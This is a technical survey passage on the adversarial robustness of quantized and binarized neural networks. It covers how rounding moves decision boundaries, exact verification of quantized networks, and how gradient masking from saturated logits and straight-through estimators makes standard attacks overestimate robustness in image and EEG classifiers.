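The only adaptation to the quantizers that Chen and colleagues report is the straight-through estimator, which supplies a gradient but doesn't show how close each coordinate is to a threshold. With a budget of 0.01 and a step of 0.1, about a fifth of evenly spread coordinates would be close enough to a threshold for an attacker to push them across it. Each frame has 75 coordinates (25 joints in three dimensions), so the attacker could push about 15 across per frame, and each crossing would change the rounded coordinate by ten times the budget. An attack designed for this quantizer would search only among those crossings.

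## Coarser weights and biases and the position of the decision boundary

Rounding the weights and biases moves a network's decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted class switches. Some researchers expect the new boundary to be more robust to small perturbations. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, considered binary networks a natural defence partly because restricting weights to −1 and +1 heavily regularizes a network, which keeps it from fitting accidental details of its training data. A network with few possible weights has less freedom to bend its boundary around unusual training images, so the boundary should be simpler and small perturbations should cross it less often.

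This argument treats three different properties of a boundary as one. A simple boundary has few bends, but even a straight line, the simplest boundary, can pass right beside a data point. A boundary that is hard to find makes the attacker's search fail, even if a small change would be enough to cross it. Only distance makes a classifier robust, because a distant boundary forces the attacker to make a large change.

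### Two weights and a straight line

Suppose a classifier computes the score 0.9x₁ + 0.2x₂ and predicts class A when the score is positive. For any linear classifier with weights w and bias b, the L2 distance from a point x to the boundary is

distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₂

The bias here is 0 and the norm of the weights is about 0.92. Binarizing the weights to (1, 1) raises the norm to about 1.41 and rotates the boundary by about 32 degrees. The table shows the effect on three points of class A.

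| Point | Original score | Original distance | Binarized score | Binarized distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| (0.5, −0.6) | 0.33 | 0.36 | −0.10 | 0.07, on the wrong side |

The boundary moved closer to the first point, away from the second, and past the third, which the classifier now gets wrong even without an attack.

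*Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* splits up the change in a layer's output in a way that explains this. If rounding changes the weights W by ΔW and an attacker changes the input x by Δx, the output changes by

W·Δx + ΔW·x + ΔW·Δx

The term ΔW·x moves the boundary even without an attack. In the example, ΔW is (0.1, 0.8), which adds −0.3 to the score of (1, −0.5) and +0.45 to that of (0.5, 0.5). The paper drops the last term on the assumption that it is much smaller than the others. That is reasonable for fine rounding but not for binarization, which here raises the second weight from 0.2 to 1, so any change the attacker makes to x₂ affects the score five times as much as before.

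The gain for the point (0.5, 0.5) also depends on measuring distance in L2. Under an L-infinity bound, the distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Binarizing the weights leaves this distance at 0.50 for that point and reduces it from 0.73 to 0.25 for (1, −0.5). For a given L2 distance, the L-infinity distance is smallest when all the weights have the same magnitude, as binary weights do. With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, a linear boundary with binary weights at an L2 distance of 2.8 is only 0.1 away in L-infinity.

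Coarse weights cannot place the decision boundary farther from the data than full-precision weights could. A network with binary weights is a full-precision network whose weights are all −1 or +1, so full-precision training could in principle have produced it. Coarse weights can help only if ordinary training misses boundaries that lie far from the data and the restriction happens to steer training towards them, and whether this happens has to be measured.

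### Rounding a bias

Rounding the bias shifts the boundary parallel to itself by the rounding error divided by the norm of the weights. If the classifier above had a bias of 0.1 and rounding changed it to 0, the boundary would shift by 0.1/0.92, or about 0.11. Correctly classified points of class A would then be 0.11 closer to the boundary and those of class B 0.11 farther away, so there is no general reason to expect rounding the bias to improve robustness.

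The size of the shift depends on how finely the scheme rounds biases. Google's 8-bit scheme uses 32-bit biases, which gave a bias step of 0.0005 in the earlier example, so rounding would move this boundary by less than 0.0003. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, rounded biases as coarsely as weights. Their 6-bit networks have a step of 1/4, so rounding to the nearest value could move the same boundary by up to 0.14.

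### Measurements on binary and 3-bit networks

Galloway and colleagues trained small convolutional networks in three sizes on MNIST, with binary weights and activations in the hidden layers. The plain binary networks produced raw outputs about four times as large as usual, which can make the gradient of the loss vanish. To prevent this, the researchers also trained a version with a small learned scaling factor. They attacked all the networks with FGSM at an L-infinity bound of 0.3, first with white-box access and then by transferring adversarial examples from a substitute network trained to imitate the target. The ranges below cover the three sizes.

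| Network | Accuracy, white-box FGSM | Accuracy, transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17–22% | 73–79% |
| Binary | 59–78% | 39–55% |
| Binary with scaling factor | 11–16% | 51–56% |

The plain binary networks did worse than the full-precision networks under transfer. They looked far more robust under the white-box attack, but the scaling factor removed that advantage. Every successful transfer is a real adversarial example within the bound, so at least 45% to 61% of the test images had one (counting the roughly 2% that the networks misclassified anyway). The white-box attack found them for only 22% to 41%. The boundary was harder to find, but these results give no evidence that it was farther away.

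The plain binary networks made about twice as many errors on clean test images as the full-precision networks (2.2–2.3% against 1.1–1.2%), and Galloway and colleagues describe the binary ones as underfitting. If binary weights regularized these networks usefully, one might also expect them to lower this error rate.

They do credit regularization for a result on CIFAR-10. Under transferred FGSM attacks, adversarially trained binary networks kept 24% to 28% accuracy, compared with 17% to 22% for full-precision ones. Without adversarial training, the binary networks were no better (20–21% against 22–23%). The perturbation bound was again 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255, so the test provides little evidence about the small perturbations that the regularization argument concerns.

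*Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* also reports discouraging results for 3-bit weights. On MNIST, accuracy barely changed on clean images but fell under all six white-box attacks, for instance from 4.38% to 2.63% under PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 2.2% to 11.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 47.9%, and accuracy under a weak transferred FGSM attack fell from 55.1% to 22.6%. The researchers seem to have rounded the weights after training. If so, these figures show the effect of moving the boundary but not the effect of training with coarse weights.

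### Flat outputs and the distance to the boundary

Coarse activations make a boundary hard to find because they flatten the output on either side of it without moving it. If the earlier linear classifier outputs only the sign of its score, the output is +1 everywhere on one side of the line and −1 everywhere on the other. Its slope drops from 0.92 to 0, but the line stays where it was, and the point (1, −0.5) is still 0.87 away from it.

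In a larger network, the rounding thresholds of the first quantized layer divide the input space into small cells. All inputs in one cell produce the same rounded activations and, if every path through the network passes through that layer, the same output. The output is then piecewise constant, with a gradient of zero inside each cell. The gradient is zero whether or not the network classifies the neighbouring cell correctly, so it doesn't show how close the nearest misclassified input is.

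Galloway and colleagues trained a toy network to compute the logical AND of two inputs. The network learned a reasonable decision boundary with or without a binary layer. With the binary layer, however, the derivative of its output became jagged, and it almost disappeared when they doubled the number of hidden neurons. They claim that the binary network's boundary represents the true function better, but they report no distances for it.

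An attacker can measure the distance to the decision boundary without gradients, using only the predicted class. A decision-based attack starts from an input that the network misclassifies and moves towards the original while staying in the wrong class. For the point (1, −0.5), it might start at (−1, −0.5) and repeatedly halve the interval between a correctly and an incorrectly classified input until it reaches (0.11, −0.5), at a distance of 0.89. Moving along the boundary from there reduces the distance to the minimum of 0.87. The search works just as well when the classifier outputs only a sign.

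The QCLR experiments showed why measuring the distance to the decision boundary is useful. Quantizing one network's features stopped most PGD attacks, but the black-box attack BASAR then needed smaller changes than before. A search of this kind gives only an upper bound on that distance, because a better search might find a closer point, and ruling that out requires a proof.

### Binary networks as logical formulas

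An exact verifier encodes the attacker's task as a set of constraints. The input may differ from the original by at most ε, every neuron must follow the network's arithmetic, and the predicted class must be wrong. A solver then either finds an input that satisfies all the constraints, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists.

For a binary network, these constraints can be written as a Boolean formula. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a neuron with two inputs, weights of 1 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. Batch normalization, which has four parameters, rescales the sum before the neuron takes its sign. With the paper's values, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1. Each input is −1 or +1, so the difference is −2, 0 or 2, and the condition fails only when x₁ is −1 and x₂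 is +1. The neuron is therefore equivalent to the statement "x₁ is +1 or x₂ is −1".

Any bias between about −1.77 and 0.23 would give the same statement. Rounding the bias to −1 or 0 would not change the statement, because the boundary would move through a gap that contains no possible input.

A neuron with many inputs counts how many of them match the sign of their weight and outputs +1 if the count reaches a threshold. The formula builds up this count one input at a time. At least j of the first i inputs match if at least j of the first i − 1 did, or if at least j − 1 of them did and input i matches too.

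Narodytska and colleagues verified networks with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons on MNIST and two harder variants of it. The formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The table gives the results of their counterexample-guided search on 200 correctly classified digits with photographic backgrounds, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The network was 70% accurate on this dataset.

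| Largest change per pixel | Proven robust | Adversarial example found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 | 4 | 112 | 84 |

A change of 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, or 2% of the range, was enough to fool the network on more than half of the images, which came from the hardest of the three datasets to attack. A binary network's decision boundary can therefore lie very close to the data. The results cannot show whether binarization brought the boundary closer, because there was no full-precision network for comparison. The network also binarized its input pixels, so a tiny change to a grey pixel near the threshold could flip its binary value.

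### More bits do not always help

Giacobbe and colleagues extended exact verification to networks with several bits per number. The difficulty lies in reproducing the device's arithmetic exactly. With F bits after the binary point, a neuron in their networks computes

output = clamp(bias + truncate(2^(−F) · Σ weight · input))

where all stored values are integers. They passed this rule, bit by bit, to a solver that reasons about fixed-width integers. The order of the additions turned out to matter a great deal. When the formula added up the products one after another, as the hardware does, the solver finished only at 6 bits. When the formula split each sum into halves recursively, it coped with up to 10 bits.

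Their MNIST classifier had 890 neurons, of which 784 were input pixels, 96 were hidden and 10 were outputs. They tested 300 images, with pixel changes of at most 1 for the first 200 and at most 2 for the rest. The accuracies below cover the 244 images for which they got a definite result at every precision. "Missed" is the share of images for which an iterated version of FGSM failed to find an existing adversarial example.

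| Bits | Clean accuracy | Proven robust accuracy | Missed | Median solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 1.2% | 18 min |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 1.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 0.8% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.8% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0% | 8 h 58 min |
| Full precision | 94.7% | 91.4% | 0% | not given |

Robust accuracy rose with the number of bits and then levelled off, mostly because the coarser networks misclassified more clean images. The gap between clean and robust accuracy was between 2.9 and 5.3 points, or 7 to 13 images, with no clear trend. So at these very small perturbations, there was no sign that coarser weights and biases moved the decision boundary away from the data. The gradient attack missed a few adversarial examples at 6 to 9 bits and none at 10 bits or full precision, so low precision again made some of them harder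 to find.

For individual images, the effect of precision was not monotonic. Some were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10, and others were vulnerable at 7 bits but robust at 8. Giacobbe and colleagues explain this with the number 5/16, which rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. If the network's decision depended on whether this value exceeded 0.3, the decision would change between one and two bits and change back at three. They also constructed a network with one input and four hidden neurons that is robust around one point with one or three fractional bits but not with two.

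A robustness result proved for the full-precision network therefore does not necessarily hold for its quantized version. A quarter of the 244 images were robust at full precision but not at 6 bits, and 3.3% were robust at 6 bits but not at full precision. At 10 bits, each kind of disagreement affected 0.4% of the images.

### The limits of exact verification

These methods scale poorly. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. At 6 bits they proved 99% of the tested images robust, in a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes, but from 7 bits upwards every case exceeded the 16-hour limit. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) reports encodings several orders of magnitude faster than existing tools. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, still describe the exact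 methods as expensive and hard to scale.

Using fewer bits shortened the solving times above, but verification remains hard in the worst case. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, proved that verifying a quantized network is NP-complete, as it is for a network with exact arithmetic. A proposed adversarial example is quick to check, but no known algorithm can quickly rule out all adversarial examples in every case. The 2020 report proved a result suggesting that quantized networks were harder to verify than exact ones, but Alsmann and colleagues attribute that result to the richer language the report allowed for stating the property to verify, not to quantization.

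Debbas and colleagues give up exactness for speed. They bound the quantization error, the difference between the outputs of the original and quantized networks, over a whole region of inputs. Where a value may cross a rounding threshold, their basic approximation replaces rounding with the value plus or minus half a step, which is always valid but sometimes looser than necessary. On ACAS Xu, a benchmark of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, one version of the method gave bounds 70% to 85% narrower than those from an earlier technique for the two smallest input regions, but the earlier technique gave tighter bounds for larger regions.

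Bounds like these could extend a robustness proof from one precision to another. Suppose a verifier proves that, in the full-precision network, the correct class's output exceeds every other class's by at least 0.4 throughout the region an attacker can reach. If quantization changes each output by less than 0.2 in that region, the correct class still leads, so rounding has not moved the decision boundary into the region and the quantized network is robust there too.

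## Disrupted gradients: why standard attacks fail on quantized networks

Exact verification works only for small networks. For larger ones, researchers estimate robustness by attacking the network, usually with gradients, and quantization can make gradients useless without moving the decision boundary. It can do this in three ways. Rounding has a slope of zero, so no gradient passes through it. The straight-through estimator supplies a slope, but sometimes the wrong one. Coarse weights can make a network so confident in its prediction that the loss no longer responds to small changes in the image. An attacker can often get around each problem, but the remedy for one does not fix the others.

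### The two parts of the input gradient

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Suppose a network produces a raw output, or logit, a_j for each class j. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_j = e^(a_j) / Σ e^(a_i)

The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p_k, where k is the correct class. Since log p_k = a_k − log Σ e^(a_i), the derivative of the loss with respect to a_j is p_j − y_j, where y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The chain rule then gives

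∇ₓ loss = (p − y) · J

Gupta and Ajanthan call p − y the error signal. J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each input value. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns.

Under an L-infinity bound, the attacks keep only the sign of each entry in this product, so the size of a nonzero entry makes no difference. An entry of zero has no sign, and the attacks leave the corresponding input value unchanged.

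Quantizing the weights disrupts gradient attacks differently from quantizing the activations. If only the weights are quantized, the output is still as smooth a function of the image as before, so the attacker can compute the Jacobian J exactly, and a vanishing gradient most likely comes from the error signal. If the activations are quantized, the output changes in steps as the image changes, so J is zero almost everywhere and the attacker has to use an approximation instead.

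### Saturated outputs

Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a logit 120 higher than the wrong one. The probability of the wrong class is then about e^(−120), or 8 × 10^(−53). The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10^(−45), so the computer stores a probability of 0 for the wrong class and 1 for the correct one. Both entries of the error signal are then exactly zero, so the gradient is also exactly zero, whatever the Jacobian.

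The error signal starts to degrade at much smaller gaps. At a gap of 20, the wrong class has a probability of 2 × 10^(−9), which 32-bit arithmetic can store. But the 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10^(−8) apart, so the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and its entry in the error signal becomes 0. An attacker can still use the gradient to raise the wrong logit, but no longer to lower the correct one.

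Binary weights easily produce gaps this large. A logit that sums 512 activations of size 1 can range from −512 to 512 if the weights are −1 and +1, but only from about −26 to 26 if the weights have size 0.05.

An attacker can fix this by multiplying all the logits by a positive constant β before computing the loss. Scaling doesn't change which logit is largest, so every prediction stays the same. With β = 0.05, the gap of 120 shrinks to 6, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.0025, and the error signal is (−0.0025, 0.0025). The attacker can follow the resulting gradient, and any adversarial example it leads to also fools the original network.

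### Wrong slopes

An attacker has to replace the zero slopes of coarse activations with more useful ones. Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The smooth ramps they used against thermometer encoding are one case of it, and the straight-through estimator is the simplest. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the smooth function in the forward pass too worked much less well or not at all.

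For binary activations, the usual substitute has a slope of 1 where the neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, and a slope of 0 elsewhere. Even in a tiny network, it can point the wrong way. Take one input x and three neurons:

h₁ = sign(x + 0.1)

h₂ = sign(0.8 − x)

h₃ = sign(0.9 − x)

score = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2

A positive score means class A. At x = 0, all three neurons (h₁, h₂ and h₃) output +1 and the score is 1. Suppose an attacker can change x by up to 0.2 and wants a negative score. The straight-through estimator gives the neurons slopes of 1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1, so the attacker increases x to lower the score. But the score is still 1 at x = 0.2, because h₂ and h₃ flip only once x passes 0.8 and 0.9. Decreasing x to just below −0.1 would have worked, because h₁ flips there and the score drops to −1.

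The estimator gives all three neurons slopes of the same size, although one is much closer to its threshold than the others. Rescaling the output would not help, because it leaves the sign of the gradient unchanged.

### Signs of gradient masking

Of nine defences that the ICLR 2018 conference had accepted, Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on uninformative gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. They list five signs that an attack is failing for this reason:

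- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not always succeed. Such an attacker could simply turn the image into one of another class.
- Random sampling (of 100,000 points within the bound, say) finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
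- A much larger bound does not make the attack more successful.

Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may be incomplete, so a defence that shows none of these signs could still be masking its gradients.

### Binary networks on MNIST

Galloway and colleagues found evidence of both saturated outputs and misleading slopes in their binary networks. The table shows accuracy on MNIST under white-box FGSM, which could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The kernel counts are the number of filters in the first layer, and later layers had twice as many.

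| Kernels | Full precision | Binary | Binary with scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 74% | 75% | 56% |
| 128 | 75% | 85% | 64% |
| 256 | 74% | 89% | 73% |

With 256 kernels, the learned scaling factor again removes the plain binary network's advantage over full precision. In the narrower networks, it leaves the binary version well below full precision. The plain binary network's advantage also grows with width, as expected if saturation is the cause, because neurons in a wider layer sum more terms of size 1.

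Galloway and colleagues compare this with defensive distillation, an earlier defence that trained a network with its logits divided by a large constant and then deployed it without the division. The logits were then much larger than in training, which saturated the softmax and made gradient attacks fail. Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence by guessing the constant or by using a black-box attack. The transfer results at a bound of 0.3 showed that black-box attacks also worked better on the plain binary networks.

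The scaling factor is an imperfect control because it was part of the network during training and could have changed the decision boundary. Rescaling the logits after training avoids this problem.

The binary networks kept more accuracy than the full-precision ones under the iterative attack of Carlini and Wagner, and saturation doesn't explain why. This attack uses an optimizer to push the logits towards a chosen wrong class while keeping the L2 size of the change small. It works on the logits directly, so a saturated softmax should not affect it. After 100 iterations, all but two of the full-precision networks had zero accuracy, and the best had 1.8%. Plain binary networks with 32 to 256 kernels kept between 7% and 22%. After 1,000 iterations, which took about a hundred times as long as training the networks, a binary network still had 19%.

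Galloway and colleagues attribute this to the jagged gradients of binary activations. They call this kind of masking harder to overcome than saturation, and think it gives binary networks a real advantage against such attacks. But the attack sets no limit on the size of the change, so a working version would always succeed. By the third sign on the list above, the remaining 19% shows that the attack failed, not that the networks were robust. (The researchers also tried networks that choose binary weights at random on each run, which makes the gradients random as well.)

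### Quantization with tanh

In *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Rakin, Yi and colleagues claimed much larger gains on CIFAR-10. Their quantizer uses tanh to squeeze each activation into the range −1 to 1, then rounds it to one of a few levels, which with 2 bits are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. In a "dynamic" version, the network also learns the thresholds between levels. The researchers trained their networks on PGD adversarial examples and expected the quantizers to stop perturbations from growing from layer to layer.

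At a bound of about 8/255, their full-precision ResNet-18 kept 48.7% accuracy under seven steps of PGD, and the best dynamic version kept 79.8%. Their other results for dynamic quantization already showed signs of masking:

| Activation bits | White-box PGD | White-box FGSM | Transferred from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 74.5% | 60.9% |
| 2 | 79.8% | 76.4% | 60.5% |
| 1 | 77.6% | 76.1% | 49.2% |

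At every bit-width, one step of FGSM lowered accuracy more than seven steps of PGD, and adversarial examples made on another network lowered it more than either. Examples made on AlexNet, an older network, had little effect (accuracy was 80% to 83%), but this shows only that they were poorly suited to attacking this target.

Rakin and colleagues also ran ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients by making tiny changes to the image and measuring how the outputs respond. It fooled the full-precision network on 81.75% of 200 images but never fooled the quantized ones. They count this as evidence of robustness, although they explain that quantization stopped ZOO from estimating the gradient. If a tiny change crosses no threshold, the output stays the same and the estimated gradient is zero. A black-box attack that relies on estimated gradients therefore has the same weakness as a white-box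 attack, and its failure doesn't rule out gradient masking.

A test on networks without adversarial training better supports their claim. The Carlini-Wagner attack always succeeded on these networks, but the average L2 change it made rose from 0.12 at full precision to 0.55 with 1-bit activations. Some of this increase may reflect real robustness, but the attack could also have missed closer adversarial examples, as Rakin and colleagues acknowledge.

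Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with fixed 2-bit tanh quantization and added 2-bit quantization with ReLU6 as a control. All three networks below are ResNet-18s trained on PGD examples from CIFAR-10. The black-box attack transferred PGD examples from a VGG-16 trained the same way.

| Activations | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
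| 2-bit with tanh | 81.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| 2-bit with ReLU6 | 79.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% |

A white-box attacker could also have used the transferred examples. The tanh network's true accuracy against a white-box attacker is therefore at most 61.6%, and white-box PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 9.4% of the images. As expected, the white-box attack did more damage than the black-box attack to the other two networks. Under the black-box attack, both quantized networks were less accurate than the full-precision one.

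Lin and colleagues attribute the masking to tanh, because the ReLU6 network had just as few bits and showed none. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.01 at an input of 3, and the backward pass multiplies these slopes across layers. The straight-through estimator replaces the slope of the rounding step but not the slope of tanh.

Adversarial training may also have made the masking worse. It lowers a network's loss whenever the training attack fails, whether because the decision boundary is far away or because the gradients are useless. Lin and colleagues saw this without the tanh quantizer, in a Wide ResNet trained on FGSM examples. The network kept 94.2% accuracy under white-box FGSM but only 51.7% under black-box FGSM.

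### Rescaling the logits of binary networks

Gupta and Ajanthan tested whether binary networks are still robust once an attacker fixes the saturated outputs. They trained the networks normally and did not change them afterwards. Only the attack used rescaled logits, with the gradient

∇ₓ loss = β · (p(β) − y) · J

where p(β) is the softmax of the rescaled logits. A large β makes the error signal vanish. A very small β gives all classes nearly equal probabilities, so the attack pushes towards every wrong class at once and not mainly towards the closest one. Gupta and Ajanthan have two ways to choose a value in between.

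Network Jacobian scaling first sets β to 1 divided by the average singular value of J, so that the rescaled logits respond to the image neither too strongly nor too weakly. It then checks that the probability of the correct class is at least a margin ρ below 1. They set ρ to 0.01. With d classes and a difference γ between the largest and smallest logits, the margin is guaranteed if

β < −log(ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ))) / γ

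For the two-class example with a gap of 120, the limit is 4.6/120, or 0.038, which gives an error signal of 0.01.

Hessian norm scaling tries 100 values of β for each image and keeps the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image, as measured by the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If a network has two classes and its logits are linear near the image, this size is proportional to β² · p · (1 − p), which is largest when the gap between the logits, multiplied by β, is about 2.4. For an original gap of 120, β is 0.02 and the error signal is about 0.08.

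Neither method costs much. Creating one adversarial example with FGSM took 0.015 seconds without rescaling, 0.016 with Jacobian scaling and 0.093 with Hessian scaling.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity bound of 8/255. PGD took 20 steps of 2/255. The restarts column gives the accuracy left after 20 runs from different random starting points, and the last column gives the accuracy when the attack uses Jacobian scaling.

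| Network | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | Auto-PGD with DLR loss | Square Attack | PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.55% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% | 0.41% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.57% | 1.94% | 6.32% | 21.45% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.79% | 2.25% | 0.00% |
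| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32% | 38.49% | 8.23% | 1.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.38% | 16.67% | 0.01% |

Ordinary PGD made the binary networks look more robust, by as much as 78 points for VGG-16. Rescaling the logits removed the whole advantage, but adding random restarts did not, and neither did tuning PGD's step size on the ResNet-18 networks.

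Two of the five signs had already pointed to gradient masking. More PGD steps did not improve the attack on binary ResNet-18 networks, and examples transferred from the full-precision network did more damage than the white-box attack. But a larger perturbation bound did make PGD more successful, so a researcher who checked only that sign would have missed the masking. Gupta and Ajanthan suggest that PGD's random first step explains why the larger bound helped.

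For the networks where only the weights are binary, the evidence strongly favours saturation as the cause. AutoAttack's scale-independent DLR loss divides the gap between the correct class's logit and its closest rival's by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so large logits can't saturate it. Switching PGD to this loss alone reduced the binary-weight ResNet-18's accuracy to 0%. The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left about the same accuracy on these networks as on the full-precision ones.

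Gupta and Ajanthan's measurements on 500 correctly classified images also fit this explanation. If all 3,072 entries of an image's gradient are nonzero, the vector of their signs has a Euclidean length of about 55. The average length was about 55 for the full-precision ResNet-18 and 44 for the network with binary weights. If each image's gradient vanished either completely or not at all, an average of 44 means that it vanished on about a fifth of the images, not far from the 27% that the binary network still classified correctly under PGD.

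For PGD to work, the error signal also has to be well above the smallest number a computer can store. When Gupta and Ajanthan set the signal's minimum at 10^(−15), the binary-weight ResNet-18 kept 9.61% accuracy under PGD. Its accuracy fell to 0.04% with a minimum of 10^(−9) and to 0% with a minimum of 10^(−5).

Saturation only partly explains why attacks fail on networks with binary activations. On ResNet-18, the sign vectors already had their full length, yet PGD left 8.57% accuracy, and switching to the DLR loss reduced this only to 4.57%. Wrong slopes from the straight-through estimator probably account for some of the rest. With rescaled logits, a single step of FGSM left 19.5% accuracy on this network, compared with 3.5% for binary weights alone and 5.6% at full precision, but twenty steps left only 0.03%. One would expect this if each gradient were somewhat wrong but right often enough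 to add up over many steps.

The Square Attack doesn't use gradients, but it can still overestimate robustness. It left 17% to 21% accuracy on the networks with binary activations, but rescaled PGD found adversarial examples for nearly all of the images that were still classified correctly. The Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. If the outputs are flat, fewer trials produce a visible improvement.

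The Brendel & Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary, did better. It reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations to 0.81% and that of the matching VGG-16 to 0.10%, but took hours to run.

A few small differences remained after rescaling. Under an L2 bound of about 0.47, a ResNet-50 with binary weights and activations kept 6.7% accuracy, compared with 0.07% at full precision. On CIFAR-100, at an L-infinity bound of 4/255, a ResNet-50 with binary weights kept 2.3%, compared with 0%. These could be slight gains in robustness or adversarial examples that the attack still missed. (For adversarially trained networks, rescaling changed the results far less.)

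The researchers found no gradient masking in binary networks for ImageNet, which ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks fooled completely. Making every layer binary reduces accuracy on ImageNet too much, so engineers usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and add scaling factors to the layers in between. These changes should keep the logits at a normal size.

Standard quantization at 4 or 8 bits should have the same effect, because it multiplies each stored integer by the scale s and so keeps the weights close to their original values. The logits should be about as large as before, so saturation is unlikely to make the quantized network look more robust than the original. Gupta and Ajanthan expect their attack to expose false robustness in networks with several bits too, but they tested it only on binary ones.

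### Searching without gradients

An attacker can also use a solver instead of gradients, as the exact verifiers do. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, used integer programming to search for the perturbation of at most ε per pixel that most increases a chosen wrong class's output relative to the predicted class's. Each neuron becomes a binary variable, linked by inequalities to the sum that determines its sign.

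On a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the solver found the best possible perturbation for every test image at ε = 0.01, in 27 seconds on average. Doubling the width raised the average to 777 seconds, and with larger values of ε most runs reached the 30-minute limit.

Khalil and colleagues therefore developed a faster method, IProp, which works backwards one layer at a time:

1. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, compare its weights to the wrong class and the predicted class. The ideal output is +1 if the first is larger and −1 if the second is. If they are equal, the neuron makes no difference.
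2. Pick a few neurons that don't yet have their ideal output and add them to those that do. These are the targets.
3. Find outputs for the layer before that achieve as many of the targets as possible. If several choices are equally good, take the one that changes the fewest neurons.
4. Repeat back to the first hidden layer, then look for an allowed change to the image that produces the required outputs there.
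5. Run the changed image through the network, and keep the change if it favours the wrong class more than the best one so far.

In the three-neuron example, the ideal output for every neuron is −1. Flipping h₂ or h₃ would require changing x by more than 0.8, which exceeds the bound of 0.2. Flipping h₁ requires a change of just over 0.1, so it is possible. A search like this finds the solution that the straight-through estimator missed.

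Khalil and colleagues tested networks with two to five hidden layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. IProp fooled nearly all of them more often than an iterated version of FGSM did. On small networks with small perturbation bounds, IProp came close to the solver's best possible results. FGSM mostly stopped improving after about 30 seconds, while IProp kept finding stronger attacks. Starting IProp from a perturbation found by FGSM often helped, so the inaccurate gradients were still of some use.

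Gupta and Ajanthan found that PGD with rescaled logits fooled an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons more often than IProp did at every perturbation bound they tried. On this network, correcting the saturated outputs therefore helped the attacker more than replacing the gradients with a search. This doesn't show that the gradients were accurate, because IProp is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation.

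### Masking at 4 and 8 bits

At 8 bits, recent measurements show no sign of gradient masking. *AERIAL* (2026) evaluates networks that decode EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Under a direct (white-box) attack, the accuracy of EEGNet, a small network widely used for this task, was 22.57% after PTQ and 22.52% after QAT. Under a black-box attack, using adversarial examples made on the full-precision network, it was 22.78% and 22.70%. The black-box attack was slightly weaker, as expected without gradient masking. The full-precision network kept 22.83% under direct attack, so 8-bit rounding had almost no effect on robustness.

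The gradients of the QAT network and the full-precision network had a cosine similarity of 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. With such small steps, the straight-through estimator introduces little error. A simulation could still differ from the hardware, so *AERIAL* also reports a test on a device, using software that ran most layers in 8 bits. Under PGD, EEGNet's accuracy was 27.78% on the device and 27.58% in the matching simulation.

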